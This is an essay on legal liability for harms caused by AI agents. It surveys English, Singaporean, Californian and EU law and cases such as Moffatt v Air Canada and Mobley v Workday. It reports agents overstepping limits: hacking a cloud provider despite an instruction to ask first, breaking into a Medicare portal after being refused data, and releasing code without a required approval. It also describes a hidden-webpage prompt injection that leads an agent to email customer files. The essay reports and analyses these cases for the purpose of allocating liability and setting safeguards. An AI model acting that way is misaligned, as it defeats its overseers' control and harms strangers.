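The legal statement compares an AI company whose system is misused to a knife manufacturer, which knows that some buyers will stab people but is not generally liable when one does, because the criminal's independent decision breaks the chain of causation. An AI developer or deployer is therefore unlikely to be liable for misuse unless the system was obviously dangerous, or the company could and should have prevented the misuse.

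The taskforce compares an AI system that acts autonomously to a child. Mandagere explains that a child's act usually doesn't break the chain of causation, even if it was deliberate. In its draft, the taskforce considered whether an AI system's learning might count as an intervening event, like an act of God, but thought that courts would be slow to accept this. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce's conclusion that the developer, the deployer or both are "highly likely" to be liable for autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much would depend on the system's capabilities, its level of autonomy and how closely someone supervised it or should have.

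This conclusion means that a careless company can't avoid liability by blaming its AI agent. It can't extend to careful companies, because the taskforce also says that there is generally no liability without fault.

The different treatment seems right, partly because a criminal, unlike an agent, can in principle be sued. It also avoids a bad incentive, because if autonomy were a defence, a company could improve its legal position by giving its agents more freedom and removing the people who approve their actions.

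Some incidents will involve both misuse and autonomy. For example, a thief might hide instructions on a webpage that cause an agent reading it to email him a customer's files. The thief acted deliberately, but this attack is known to work on agents, and the deployer could have blocked the agent from emailing files to strangers. A court could reasonably hold the deployer liable under either approach.

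### How precisely must anyone foresee the act?

Whether the exception for unforeseeable acts applies depends on how a court describes the act. In the Medicare case, it was plainly foreseeable that an agent might do something unwanted, but not that it would exploit a particular flaw in a particular Australian website on 18 June. A court could choose a description between these two and ask whether OpenAI should have foreseen that an agent that was refused access to data might break in to get it. The taskforce's phrase "of the kind" suggests this middle level, but doesn't settle how broad a "kind" is.

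Older cases leave judges considerable discretion when the harm was foreseeable but the way it happened was not. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole, and an eight-year-old boy was badly burned when a lamp fell in and exploded. The explosion was unforeseeable, but the House of Lords allowed the claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable. A year later, in *Doughty v Turner*, the Court of Appeal rejected a claim by a worker burned when a cover fell into a vat of molten chemicals. A splash was foreseeable, but the cover caused an unexpected chemical reaction and the liquid erupted. It is hard to see why the manner of the accident mattered in the second case and not in the first.

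*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), applies this distinction to agents. It records the views of a working group of more than 20 people from law firms, universities, government and technology companies. One view was that an agent's unpredictability mostly concerns the manner of harm, which generally need not be foreseeable. On this view, a company running a trading agent need not foresee that the agent will steal from other users' accounts, because it can foresee financial losses from bad trades.

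Treating all financial loss as a single type of harm seems too generous to victims, because the loss from almost any costly act would then be foreseeable. Bad trades would lose the company's or its client's money, while theft takes money from strangers, whom the trading did not obviously put at risk.

The paper's main hypothetical is closer to what happened in 2026. Alice asks her personal assistant agent to book a popular class that opens at midnight. She has told it to ask permission before doing anything sensitive. The document containing her details is unavailable because the cloud provider is down for maintenance. The agent reasons that Alice is asleep and the class may soon be full, so it hacks the provider's servers. The provider loses money, and strangers whose documents become public suffer identity theft.

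IMDA published this on 20 May 2026, 29 days before the Medicare breach. The working group included someone from OpenAI, though members did not speak for their employers. OpenAI would therefore find it difficult to argue that no one could have imagined such an act. But English courts disregard far-fetched risks, and imagining a risk does not by itself make it likely enough to guard against. The group thought it arguable that hacking was an abnormal escalation for an assistant that handles daily errands.

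Real incidents are better evidence of what developers can foresee. A member of the group described an agent that fixed a bug but needed the head of engineering to approve the change. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way to release the fix without his approval. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published accounts that make it even harder for a developer to call such workarounds unforeseeable.

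How much a published incident matters depends on its date and on the defendant. Courts ask what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen at the time, so reports from August can't show what OpenAI should have known in June. A developer should also follow this research more closely than a florist who uses an agent to order flowers.

Some members of the Singapore group went further and argued that everyone already knows agents behave unexpectedly, so anyone who builds or uses one has foreseen the risk. If courts accepted this, the taskforce's exception would almost disappear. Others replied that foreseeability would remain a problem without a defined type of harm. It is probably better to ask whether a known tendency of agents, such as getting around restrictions, explains the act. This test would cover most of the 2026 incidents without making every unexpected act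 foreseeable.

### Makers of general-purpose models

The taskforce thinks that the developer of a general-purpose model is less exposed to liability than the developer of a specialised tool, because the model has so many uses that a victim may struggle to show that the developer should have foreseen the harmful one. The developer is unlikely to owe a duty of care for uses that were unforeseeable or that someone further down the supply chain failed to test properly. The more general the system, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for its developer to be liable for misuse.

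A&O Shearman calls the companies that build applications on these models the "squeezed middle", because their customers may hold them liable while the model developer's contract gives them little protection. The firm also doubts the comparison with knives, since misuse of an AI model could have far more serious and widespread consequences. It still expects successful claims against model developers to be rare, because English courts are very reluctant to recognise a duty to an unlimited group of people.

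The taskforce's reasoning is more convincing about how a model is used than about how it behaves. A developer can't foresee that a wholesaler will connect its model to a badly protected bank account, but it can test whether the model tends to get around access restrictions. That tendency may appear whether the model is paying invoices or researching medical spending, so generality should offer much less protection when the model's own behaviour caused the harm. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* interprets the statement to mean that developers are more likely to be liable the more their systems can do without human input. The most capable agents are both very general and very autonomous, so their generality makes developer liability less likely while their autonomy makes it more likely.

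Some victims will recover nothing. The taskforce concludes that if nobody was careless, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", meaning that the victim bears it. The main exception is strict liability for defective products, but in England this generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical object, such as a smart fridge. A victim may also go unpaid because the act was unforeseeable, the loss was purely financial or the criminal who misused the system has disappeared. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce acknowledges that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous systems unless tort law develops further, so "highly likely" seems rather optimistic for the agents that need least supervision.

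### What California's AB 316 removes

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Assembly Bill 316 added this rule to the Civil Code as *section 1714.46*, in force since 1 January 2026. The wording covers everyone from the model developer to the person who typed the instruction.

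The law removes only this defence, so a defendant can still present any other, including evidence about causation or foreseeability. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, defendants can also point to the fault of other people or companies. AB 316 does not create strict liability, and a victim who sues in negligence still has to prove a lack of ordinary care.

If the wholesaler's agent crashes a stranger's website with repeated requests, the wholesaler can't defend itself by saying that the agent chose to send them. It can still argue that it had set a sensible limit on requests, that nobody could have expected the agent to evade the limit, or that the model developer was to blame. Arguing that the evasion was unforeseeable comes very close to the banned defence, because the best evidence for it is the agent's independence. Judges will have to decide how much of this evidence to admit.

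The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) describes the law as a "simple but powerful guardrail". The law stops everyone in the chain from blaming a machine that can't pay damages, but they can still blame one another. If the taskforce is right that an autonomous act rarely breaks the chain of causation, English courts would probably reach a similar result without a statute.

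### What Singapore left open

Most of the Singapore group thought existing law could handle many cases, but they did not agree on who should pay in Alice's case. The companies might owe no duty to strangers, since such a duty could extend to the whole world. The companies and Alice might also all have taken reasonable care. The paper therefore leaves open who should bear the loss when an agent does something unforeseeable despite everyone's precautions.

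It also asks how to divide responsibility between model developers, who shape an agent's basic behaviour, and deployers, who know how they will use it. One possibility is that developers should deal with general risks and disclose the weaknesses they find, so that deployers can add safeguards for particular tasks.

The remaining question is how to protect people with little bargaining power. Alice's assistant came with terms that made her responsible for everything it did. If every company in the chain uses such terms, the risk falls on the consumer, who can do least about it. The group suggested simpler ways to resolve disputes, record-keeping requirements and legal presumptions that would ease victims' burden of proof.

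Members disagreed about strict liability. It would spare victims a technical argument over who was at fault, but some members feared unlimited claims and thought it would treat careful and careless companies alike. A careful company should have fewer accidents to pay for, which weakens that last objection. The group also discussed limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or capping damages.

### What negligence rewards

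Negligence law gives companies a good reason to take precautions that a court can see and compare with what others do. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that American developers are liable only if they omit a well-established precaution and the victim can prove that it would have prevented the injury. A developer that runs all the standard tests is then fairly safe from liability, even if its engineers know that the safeguards may fail.

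Following industry custom is not a complete defence, however. In 1932 Judge Hand, of the Hand formula, decided a case about two tugs that lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios either, but Hand held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could apply the same reasoning to AI developers, but a victim would need an expert who could show that the missing precaution was available and would have worked.

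Negligence law does less to limit how many agents a company runs. The taskforce says a court may ask whether it was reasonable to use AI at all, which should discourage some unsuitable uses. The court is much less likely to ask whether a company that can reasonably run one agent should run 10,000. Other people still bear whatever risk remains from 10,000 carefully managed agents.

Negligence law may also discourage companies from looking for risks. The taskforce suggests that an application developer is more likely to owe a duty of care if it has already issued updates to fix dangers. A&O Shearman acknowledges this perverse incentive but thinks other considerations outweigh it, because failing to issue an update could itself be negligent and makes an accident more likely. This argument is persuasive for a developer that already owes a duty, but less so for one that expects to owe strangers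 no duty as long as it doesn't update the product.

Testing raises a similar problem. A company can't excuse itself by skipping a test that every competent competitor runs, because courts ask what it *should* have known. But the first company to try a new test may discover a fault it can't quickly fix, and a victim could later use the results against it. If the company had never run the test, its ignorance might have looked reasonable.

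The usual reply is that the standard of care rises as knowledge spreads. A developer that ran hacking tests without monitors in 2027 would have to explain why it had ignored what happened to OpenAI, and would probably lose. Courts can raise the standard without waiting for legislation, which is a strength of negligence. But a higher standard does nothing for people harmed before a danger became well known, and new models may start to behave in new ways faster than courts can respond. Raising the standard also depends on companies searching their own records, as OpenAI did before it found the Medicare breach, and publishing what they find.

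## Companies that put agents to work: Air Canada, Workday and the duties of deployers

OpenAI and Anthropic were running their own models in the 2026 incidents, but most businesses that deploy an AI agent buy it from another company. Two decisions from 2024 address this arrangement. A Canadian tribunal made an airline pay for what its chatbot had told a customer, and an American judge let a rejected job applicant sue the company that supplied employers with screening software. Neither product could operate freely on the internet like OpenAI's agents, but both did work that employees used to do, and both claimants complained of something that apparently no person had approved.

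### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply was wrong, and it linked to a page where the airline explained that it didn't accept claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, applied for the refund within a week and then spent months emailing the airline. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't refund the difference.

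Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that claim "a remarkable submission". The airline's argument as stated was broader, since it would also have excused Air Canada for whatever its human staff told customers.

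Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which compensates someone who reasonably relies on a careless false statement. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer, and a customer had no reason to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. (The two tickets cost C$1,640.36, but the decision gives their total as C$1,630.36, so the award looks C$10 too low.)

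The tribunal found Air Canada careless on very little evidence. The airline didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the decision doesn't discuss how the airline had tested it. In effect, the wrong answer and the lack of a good explanation were enough to show carelessness. The tribunal applied negligence law, but the result comes close to strict liability for what a company's chatbot tells its customers.

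Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal's ruling. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for lawyers, the legal scholar Hedley (2024) called the ruling a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. The result still seems right, and higher courts would probably agree that a company answers for its own website. But the ruling helps only people who relied on what the company told them, which excludes a stranger whose server an agent attacks.

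Small awards also give a company only a modest incentive to fix errors. If a chatbot gives 1,000 customers the same wrong answer and each loses C$650, they lose C$650,000 in total. If only 20 bring claims, the company pays C$13,000. That is probably enough to get the company to correct a sentence on a website, but not to replace an unreliable system.

### Workday's screening software

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied through it for more than 100 jobs from 2017 on and that every employer turned him down. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

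Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers. The federal laws against discrimination in hiring apply mainly to employers, and Workday argued that it only sold software. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed much of the case to continue because these laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. "Agent" here has its older legal meaning of a person or company that acts on behalf of another, so it refers to Workday, not to its software. Lin held that a supplier can be an employer's agent if the employer delegates to it a job that employers traditionally do, such as rejecting applicants.

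Most software companies would not meet this test. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker has taken no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's software, according to Mobley, recommends some candidates and rejects others. Lin saw no reason to treat this screening differently from that of a person reading résumés.

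At the hearing, Lin asked about a supplier whose tool secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the screening. If the employer did not know and the law did not cover the supplier, apparently nobody would be liable for it. Lin concluded that Congress had already closed this gap by including agents in the definition.

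Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate. His claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group, survived. Because these claims don't require intent, they suit automated decisions much better than the hacking laws do.

The ruling decided only that Mobley's allegations, if true, would support a claim. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other applicants to join his age claim. More than 15,000 have done so. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 she allowed claims under California law by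 people who lived and applied for jobs elsewhere, because Workday had allegedly taken part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. She also let stand a claim that the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of disability.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that recruiters and hiring managers decided whom to reject, and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined the case. It adds that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence whether they applied to the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature or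 the nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because people who join a lawsuit about rejection will mostly have been rejected, whatever software the employer used.

Workday's main defence is that a human did approve the decisions. A rejection at 1:50 in the morning suggests otherwise, although an employer's fixed rule, such as requiring a particular licence, could also have produced it. If this defence succeeds, suppliers will have a reason to sell their tools as advisory and have a customer's employee click "reject", no matter how little attention the employee gives the application. A court could avoid rewarding this by asking whether recruiters ever overruled the software.

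Lin's ruling lets plaintiffs sue another defendant, while employers remain liable for their own discrimination. But the ruling depends on a definition in employment law, and most people harmed by AI agents have no similar statute to rely on.

### Legal routes to the deployer

In Moffatt's case, the tribunal attributed the chatbot's words to the airline. Contract law treats agreements made by software in much the same way. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, provides that electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A wholesaler whose agent orders 10,000 umbrellas instead of 1,000 will usually have to pay for them, unless the seller should have noticed the mistake.

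In April 2017, the trading firm B2C2's software sold the cryptocurrency ether on the Quoine exchange at about 250 times the market price. A fault had cut off the exchange's price data, and B2C2's programmer had set an extreme price for such an event. Quoine cancelled the trades, but in 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal held that they were binding. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court asked what the programmer knew and intended when writing the software. That test works for a program with fixed rules, but an agent built on a language model may choose a price that nobody considered, and then there would be no programmer's thinking about that price for a court to examine.

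Third parties have neither a contract nor a statement to rely on, so lawyers often compare the deployer to an employer. Both assign the work, profit from it and can take away the tools. The comparison is imperfect, partly because an agent can't commit a legal wrong. Employees, unlike agents, also have their own reasons to behave, since they can lose their jobs or go to prison. And the exception for acts outside the scope of employment would rarely help a deployer, since even the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was trying to finish the research OpenAI had given it. Vicarious liability could therefore cover almost everything agents do, which would make it broader than it is for employees.

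A claim of negligent selection or supervision avoids these problems because it concerns the deployer's own carelessness. A business might choose an agent unfit for the task, give it too much access or ignore warnings about it. *Law at the Speed of AI* goes further, arguing that published incidents have already put deployers on notice. On this view, a responsible director couldn't approve an agent without some means of limiting and revoking its authority. Directors also couldn't defend themselves by saying that employees had started using agents without telling them, because directors have a duty to find out what their company is doing.

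A pending case may test how much supervision the law requires. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over incidents including the Hugging Face intrusion. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it misled people about its safety. OpenAI both developed and deployed the models, so a ruling against it might not clarify how much a business that only bought its agent must do.

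### Taking care without an approver

A deployer that removes its human approver needs other ways to limit the damage, and the easiest is usually to give the agent less power. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes access control, which governs the data a system can reach, from action control, which governs what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do. The wholesaler's agent has to read invoices and pay existing suppliers, but it doesn't need to add suppliers or change anyone's bank details. If it can't do either, a forged invoice is much less dangerous.

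Spending caps limit the remaining risk. A cap of $500 on each payment does not prevent a thousand payments of $499, so the wholesaler also needs a daily limit. The bank or payment system should enforce both, because an agent that works around obstacles may also work around a written instruction. It also makes sense to limit other actions, such as requests to a stranger's website, because 100,000 individually harmless requests in an hour may crash it.

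The wholesaler should test the agent with dummy accounts before giving it real money. The tests should include missing documents and refused logins, because several of the agents in the 2026 incidents misbehaved after getting stuck. The wholesaler should repeat the tests when the developer updates the model, because the new version may behave differently.

Monitoring helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet in late May, but the tests continued. The person who receives an alert therefore needs the authority to stop the agent and a way to do so that doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. Cancelling its passwords and payment access is more reliable than telling it to stop. The shutdown also has to stop any subagents and pending payments.

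A deployer can then reserve human approval for acts it can't undo, such as deleting live data, sending customer files outside the company or paying a new account for the first time. If 20 of an agent's 2,000 daily actions are irreversible, a reviewer can check them all in forty minutes, at two minutes each. But the agent shouldn't decide which acts need approval. In the Singapore working group's example, Alice had told her assistant to ask before doing anything sensitive, and it hacked the cloud provider anyway.

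A florist with one shop will not build all this, and a court wouldn't expect it to. Agent builders could make most of it the default, so that a small deployer would be careless mainly if it switched the defaults off.

### Article 26 of the EU AI Act

European law will turn part of this list into statutory duties. Article 26 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, covers deployers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in employment, education, credit and law enforcement. It would probably apply to Workday's customers if they screened applicants in Europe, but probably not to the wholesaler for its invoice agent.

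These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

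The table compares the precautions above with the text in the European Commission's *Article 26*.

| Precaution | What Article 26 requires of the deployer |
|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Use the system according to the provider's instructions |
| Spending caps | Nothing specific |
| Testing | No general duty, but any input data the deployer controls must be relevant and representative |
| Monitoring | Monitor the system's operation and report serious incidents immediately |
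| A means of stopping the agent | Suspend use if there is reason to think the system presents a risk |
| Approval of irreversible acts | Assign trained people with authority to oversee the system, but not to approve each act |

Article 26 does more to govern what happens after something goes wrong than to limit what an agent can do beforehand. It requires deployers to keep the system's logs and, if they discover a serious incident, to tell the provider first and then the authorities. It does not require them to tell a stranger whose system the agent has entered. It also gives victims no right to compensation, although breaking one of these duties could help a victim prove carelessness under national law.

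Because the deployer's duties depend on the provider's instructions, the provider (roughly, the developer) has a good deal of influence over those duties. A provider could tell customers to have a person check every output, knowing that few will, and then blame the customer after an accident. Regulators would need to consider whether anyone could realistically follow the instructions.

Providers of high-risk systems have their own duties under the Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that when an agent is built on another company's general-purpose model, the model provider, the agent provider and the deployer each have separate obligations. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* adds that a model's autonomy and tool use can count towards classifying it as a systemic risk, which gives its provider further duties.

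General-purpose agents may also fall under the high-risk rules. The law firm Hogan Lovells reads draft guidelines to mean that a system is high-risk if its documentation doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. The firm also notes that a provider can't escape the classification just by adding human oversight. That seems sensible, because otherwise a provider could avoid the rules by appointing an approver in name only.

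### What the supply contracts do

A deployer that has compensated a victim may want to recover the money from the company that supplied the faulty agent, but their contract will usually prevent it from recovering much. In 2025, OpenAI's business terms generally limited what either side could owe the other to the amount the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. Anthropic's commercial terms and Salesforce's main agreement, which covers its Agentforce agents, set similar limits. OpenAI and Anthropic also supplied their services "as is", without promising accurate output.

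Suppose the wholesaler pays $6,000 a year for its agent, and the agent causes a stranger $400,000 in losses. Even if the wholesaler can prove that the model was at fault, a cap like this leaves it to pay $394,000 itself. OpenAI's terms for individual users allowed for at least $100, which would have been enough to cover a small loss like Fowler's eggs.

The indemnities don't fill this gap. OpenAI and Anthropic promised to defend business customers against claims that their services infringed copyright or other intellectual property. That helps a publisher, but not a wholesaler whose agent has crashed a website. OpenAI's terms also required customers to indemnify OpenAI against claims arising from applications built with its models, and the liability cap did not apply to this promise. If a third party won a claim against OpenAI over the wholesaler's agent, OpenAI might therefore recover the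 money from the wholesaler.

These terms aren't unusual for software, and suppliers have a reasonable argument for them. A developer that charges $6,000 can't know whether the customer will use the model to sort emails or to move millions of dollars, so it can't price unlimited liability. Large customers can also negotiate better terms. The law also limits such terms in some places, such as England, where a business can't exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, and most other exclusions in standard terms have to be reasonable.

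None of these terms bind a third party, who can still sue the developer for everything.

### Should deployers answer first?

Deployers are a natural choice for the main legal duties because they decide whether to use an agent, how many to run and what each can access. Developers can't make these choices for every customer. Making deployers pay for harm would discourage a business from running 10,000 agents where 100 would do, and negligence law is poor at discouraging such overuse. Victims can also usually identify the deployer more easily than the companies that supplied the agent.

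Holding deployers liable could also push developers to make their models safer. Suppose a flaw in a model costs each of 10,000 deployers $300 a year in expected damages, or $3 million in total, and the developer could fix it for $1 million. If the developer fixed the flaw, it could charge each deployer $200 more, earn an extra $2 million and still leave its customers better off. In this example, the developer has a financial reason to fix the flaw even if it isn't liable itself.

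The example works only if deployers know about the flaw and can tell that a competitor's model doesn't have it. Most can't, because the developer has the test results and a business with $300 a year at stake won't pay for an investigation. The business may run the agent for years without an accident and conclude that the model is safe. Unless the developer publishes what it finds, customers will tend to choose the cheaper model.

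Many deployers are also too small to pay for a serious accident, so they have too little reason to prevent one. Shared models make this worse, because an update that causes one agent to misbehave may affect thousands of deployers at once. *Law at the Speed of AI* raises the concern that strict liability for deployers would discourage the use of agents if businesses had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. Less use is desirable where agents do more harm than good, but a business that can't estimate the risk may give up a useful agent or keep a dangerous one.

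The case for deployer duties is therefore strongest for permissions, spending and scale, and weakest for behaviour that the model shows wherever it runs. Lin's approach in *Mobley* suits this division because it looks at what the supplier's product does instead of who signed up for it. Victims outside employment would need some other claim against the developer. Indemnities in the supply contract would pass the cost of such a claim back to the customer, but an indemnity is worthless if the customer is bankrupt. A developer that had to pay victims directly would bear the loss whenever its customer couldn't, which would give it a reason to fix the model and choose its customers more carefully.

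## Product liability for software: the European directive that applies from 9 December 2026

Most strangers harmed by an AI agent would struggle to prove that its developer was careless. Product liability could help them, because it makes manufacturers pay for the harm their defective products cause. From 9 December 2026, European product liability is due to cover software, including AI agents. Cases should be much easier for victims to prove than under negligence law, but the rules exclude most of the losses that agents caused in 2026.

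### From car wheels to software

In the nineteenth century, someone hurt by a badly made product could usually sue only the person who had sold it to them. In 1916 New York's highest court let Donald MacPherson sue Buick after a wooden wheel on his car collapsed, although he had bought the car from a dealer. Buick was liable for carelessness because an inspection would have revealed the weak wood. In 1963 California's supreme court dropped the need to prove carelessness, in a case about a power tool that threw a piece of wood at its owner's head. Six years later the court extended the rule to bystanders. European countries agreed on a similar rule in 1985.

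American lawyers distinguish three kinds of defect. A kettle has a manufacturing defect if a loose wire makes it different from others of the same model. It has a design defect if every kettle of that model boils dry because it has no cut-off switch, and a warning defect if the maker didn't explain how to use it safely. Only manufacturing defects reliably lead to strict liability. For the other two, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design or warning would have reduced a foreseeable risk, which is close to asking whether the maker was careless.

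Copies of an AI model are normally identical, so an agent rarely causes harm because of a flaw in one copy. An American victim would therefore usually have to prove a design defect, and would face many of the same arguments as in a negligence case.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) uses a single test for defects. A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. A manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that it was careful.

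### Who counts as a manufacturer

The directive defines software as a product. This applies whether the customer installs the software or uses it through the cloud, according to the recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Information, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product. A developer might argue that a chatbot's bad advice is only information, but that argument is much weaker for an agent that deletes a file.

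A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product or sells it under their own name. If a company builds an agent on another company's model, the agent builder is the manufacturer and the model is a component. When a defective model makes the agent defective, the victim can sue either company for the whole loss. The model developer can defend itself by proving that the agent's design or the builder's instructions caused the defect, but the builder remains liable. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

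A deployer that only uses an agent is not a manufacturer. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an Austrian guide for small businesses, gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT. The adviser is still responsible for mistakes in the letters, but under the older rules. A deployer becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product, which generally means changing its performance or purpose in an unplanned way that makes it more dangerous. Retraining a customer-service agent to control industrial machinery might qualify, but giving it a page of instructions probably wouldn't.

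A company that builds a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, but the directive covers the product only if it was on the EU market or in commercial use there. A developer running an experiment like OpenAI's could argue that an agent it was testing in California met neither condition, even if the agent broke into a computer in Paris.

Manufacturers can't use contracts to limit what they owe an injured person, so the liability caps in AI companies' terms don't apply to these claims. An indemnity may still pass the cost to a business customer.

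The directive excludes free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies as part of a business. A company that builds such software into a commercial agent is liable for the software's defects, and the volunteers who wrote it are not. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers software that a company offers as a free download on its website. Januschewsky suspects that it doesn't, because the setting is commercial, but isn't sure.

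### Learning and updates

Courts must consider how a product's ability to learn affects its safety. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". This is nearly the opposite of Matthias's conclusion about the lift that left an executive on the 34th floor, although she still couldn't claim for missing her meeting because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. Manufacturers also can't escape liability by listing every possible side effect, since warnings don't make a defective product safe.

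A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software under its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. Control includes the ability to supply updates, so the developer of a cloud-based agent generally remains responsible for as long as it runs the service.

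The directive doesn't oblige anyone to issue updates, but a developer that stops updating an old agent could have to pay compensation if the agent then becomes unsafe and does harm. If the developer supplies a safety update and the deployer doesn't install it, the developer is not liable for the missing update, and an injured third party would probably have to sue the deployer for negligence.

### Proving the case

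Suppose a family going away in January asks a household agent to cut the heating bill. The agent turns off the boiler, the pipes freeze and burst, and water ruins the furniture in the flat below. The neighbour has to prove the damage, a defect in the agent and the causal link between them, but doesn't have to show that the developer was at fault.

If the neighbour has enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and records of what the agent did. The developer may have to compile new documents from its data. The court must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes the agent was defective.

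A court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned, like a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. If a defect is established and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

The most useful presumption for victims of AI agents concerns technical complexity. If the neighbour would face excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link, the neighbour only has to show that the defect or link was likely. The neighbour doesn't have to explain how the model works, or even why it is hard to explain. This could matter a good deal in Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced of a fact and a 60% probability would not be enough. It would change less in a country where a 60% probability is already enough to win the case.

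The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also use the development-risk defence, under which a manufacturer isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. The developer's own knowledge is irrelevant. Whether the defence succeeds will depend largely on how broadly the court describes the defect, as with foreseeability in English law. A developer would struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered that agents sometimes pursue goals by harmful means, but it might argue this about the unusual combination of circumstances that led this agent to turn off this boiler. The recital on unexpected behaviour suggests that courts should use the broader description.

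The directive is also stricter on developers than English law is when a third party misuses an agent. If a thief uses hidden instructions to make a defective agent destroy someone's files, the thief's role doesn't reduce what the developer owes the victim.

### Is an unwanted choice a defect?

The heating agent arguably worked as designed, because it found an effective way to achieve its goal and cut the bill. Whether its choice shows a defect depends on the benchmark it is judged against.

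A careful house-sitter would have left the heating on low, so the agent did worse than a person would have. Judges could easily apply this comparison with a careful person, and it would hold an agent to the standard of the worker it replaces. But agents make different mistakes from people. Suppose house-sitters flood 10 homes in every 100,000 and the agent floods four, each through a mistake no house-sitter would make. The agent has the better record but falls short of a careful person all four times. If courts looked only at the record, the four victims would get nothing, and the developer would have little reason to correct even a fault that was cheap to fix while its agent remained safer than people.

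A court could instead compare the agent with other agents. If competing agents would not turn off a boiler in freezing weather, this one looks defective, especially if a simple temperature check would have prevented the flood. But agents built on the same few models may share a fault, and then none would look defective by comparison. The directive also forbids a court to find a product defective only because a better one exists.

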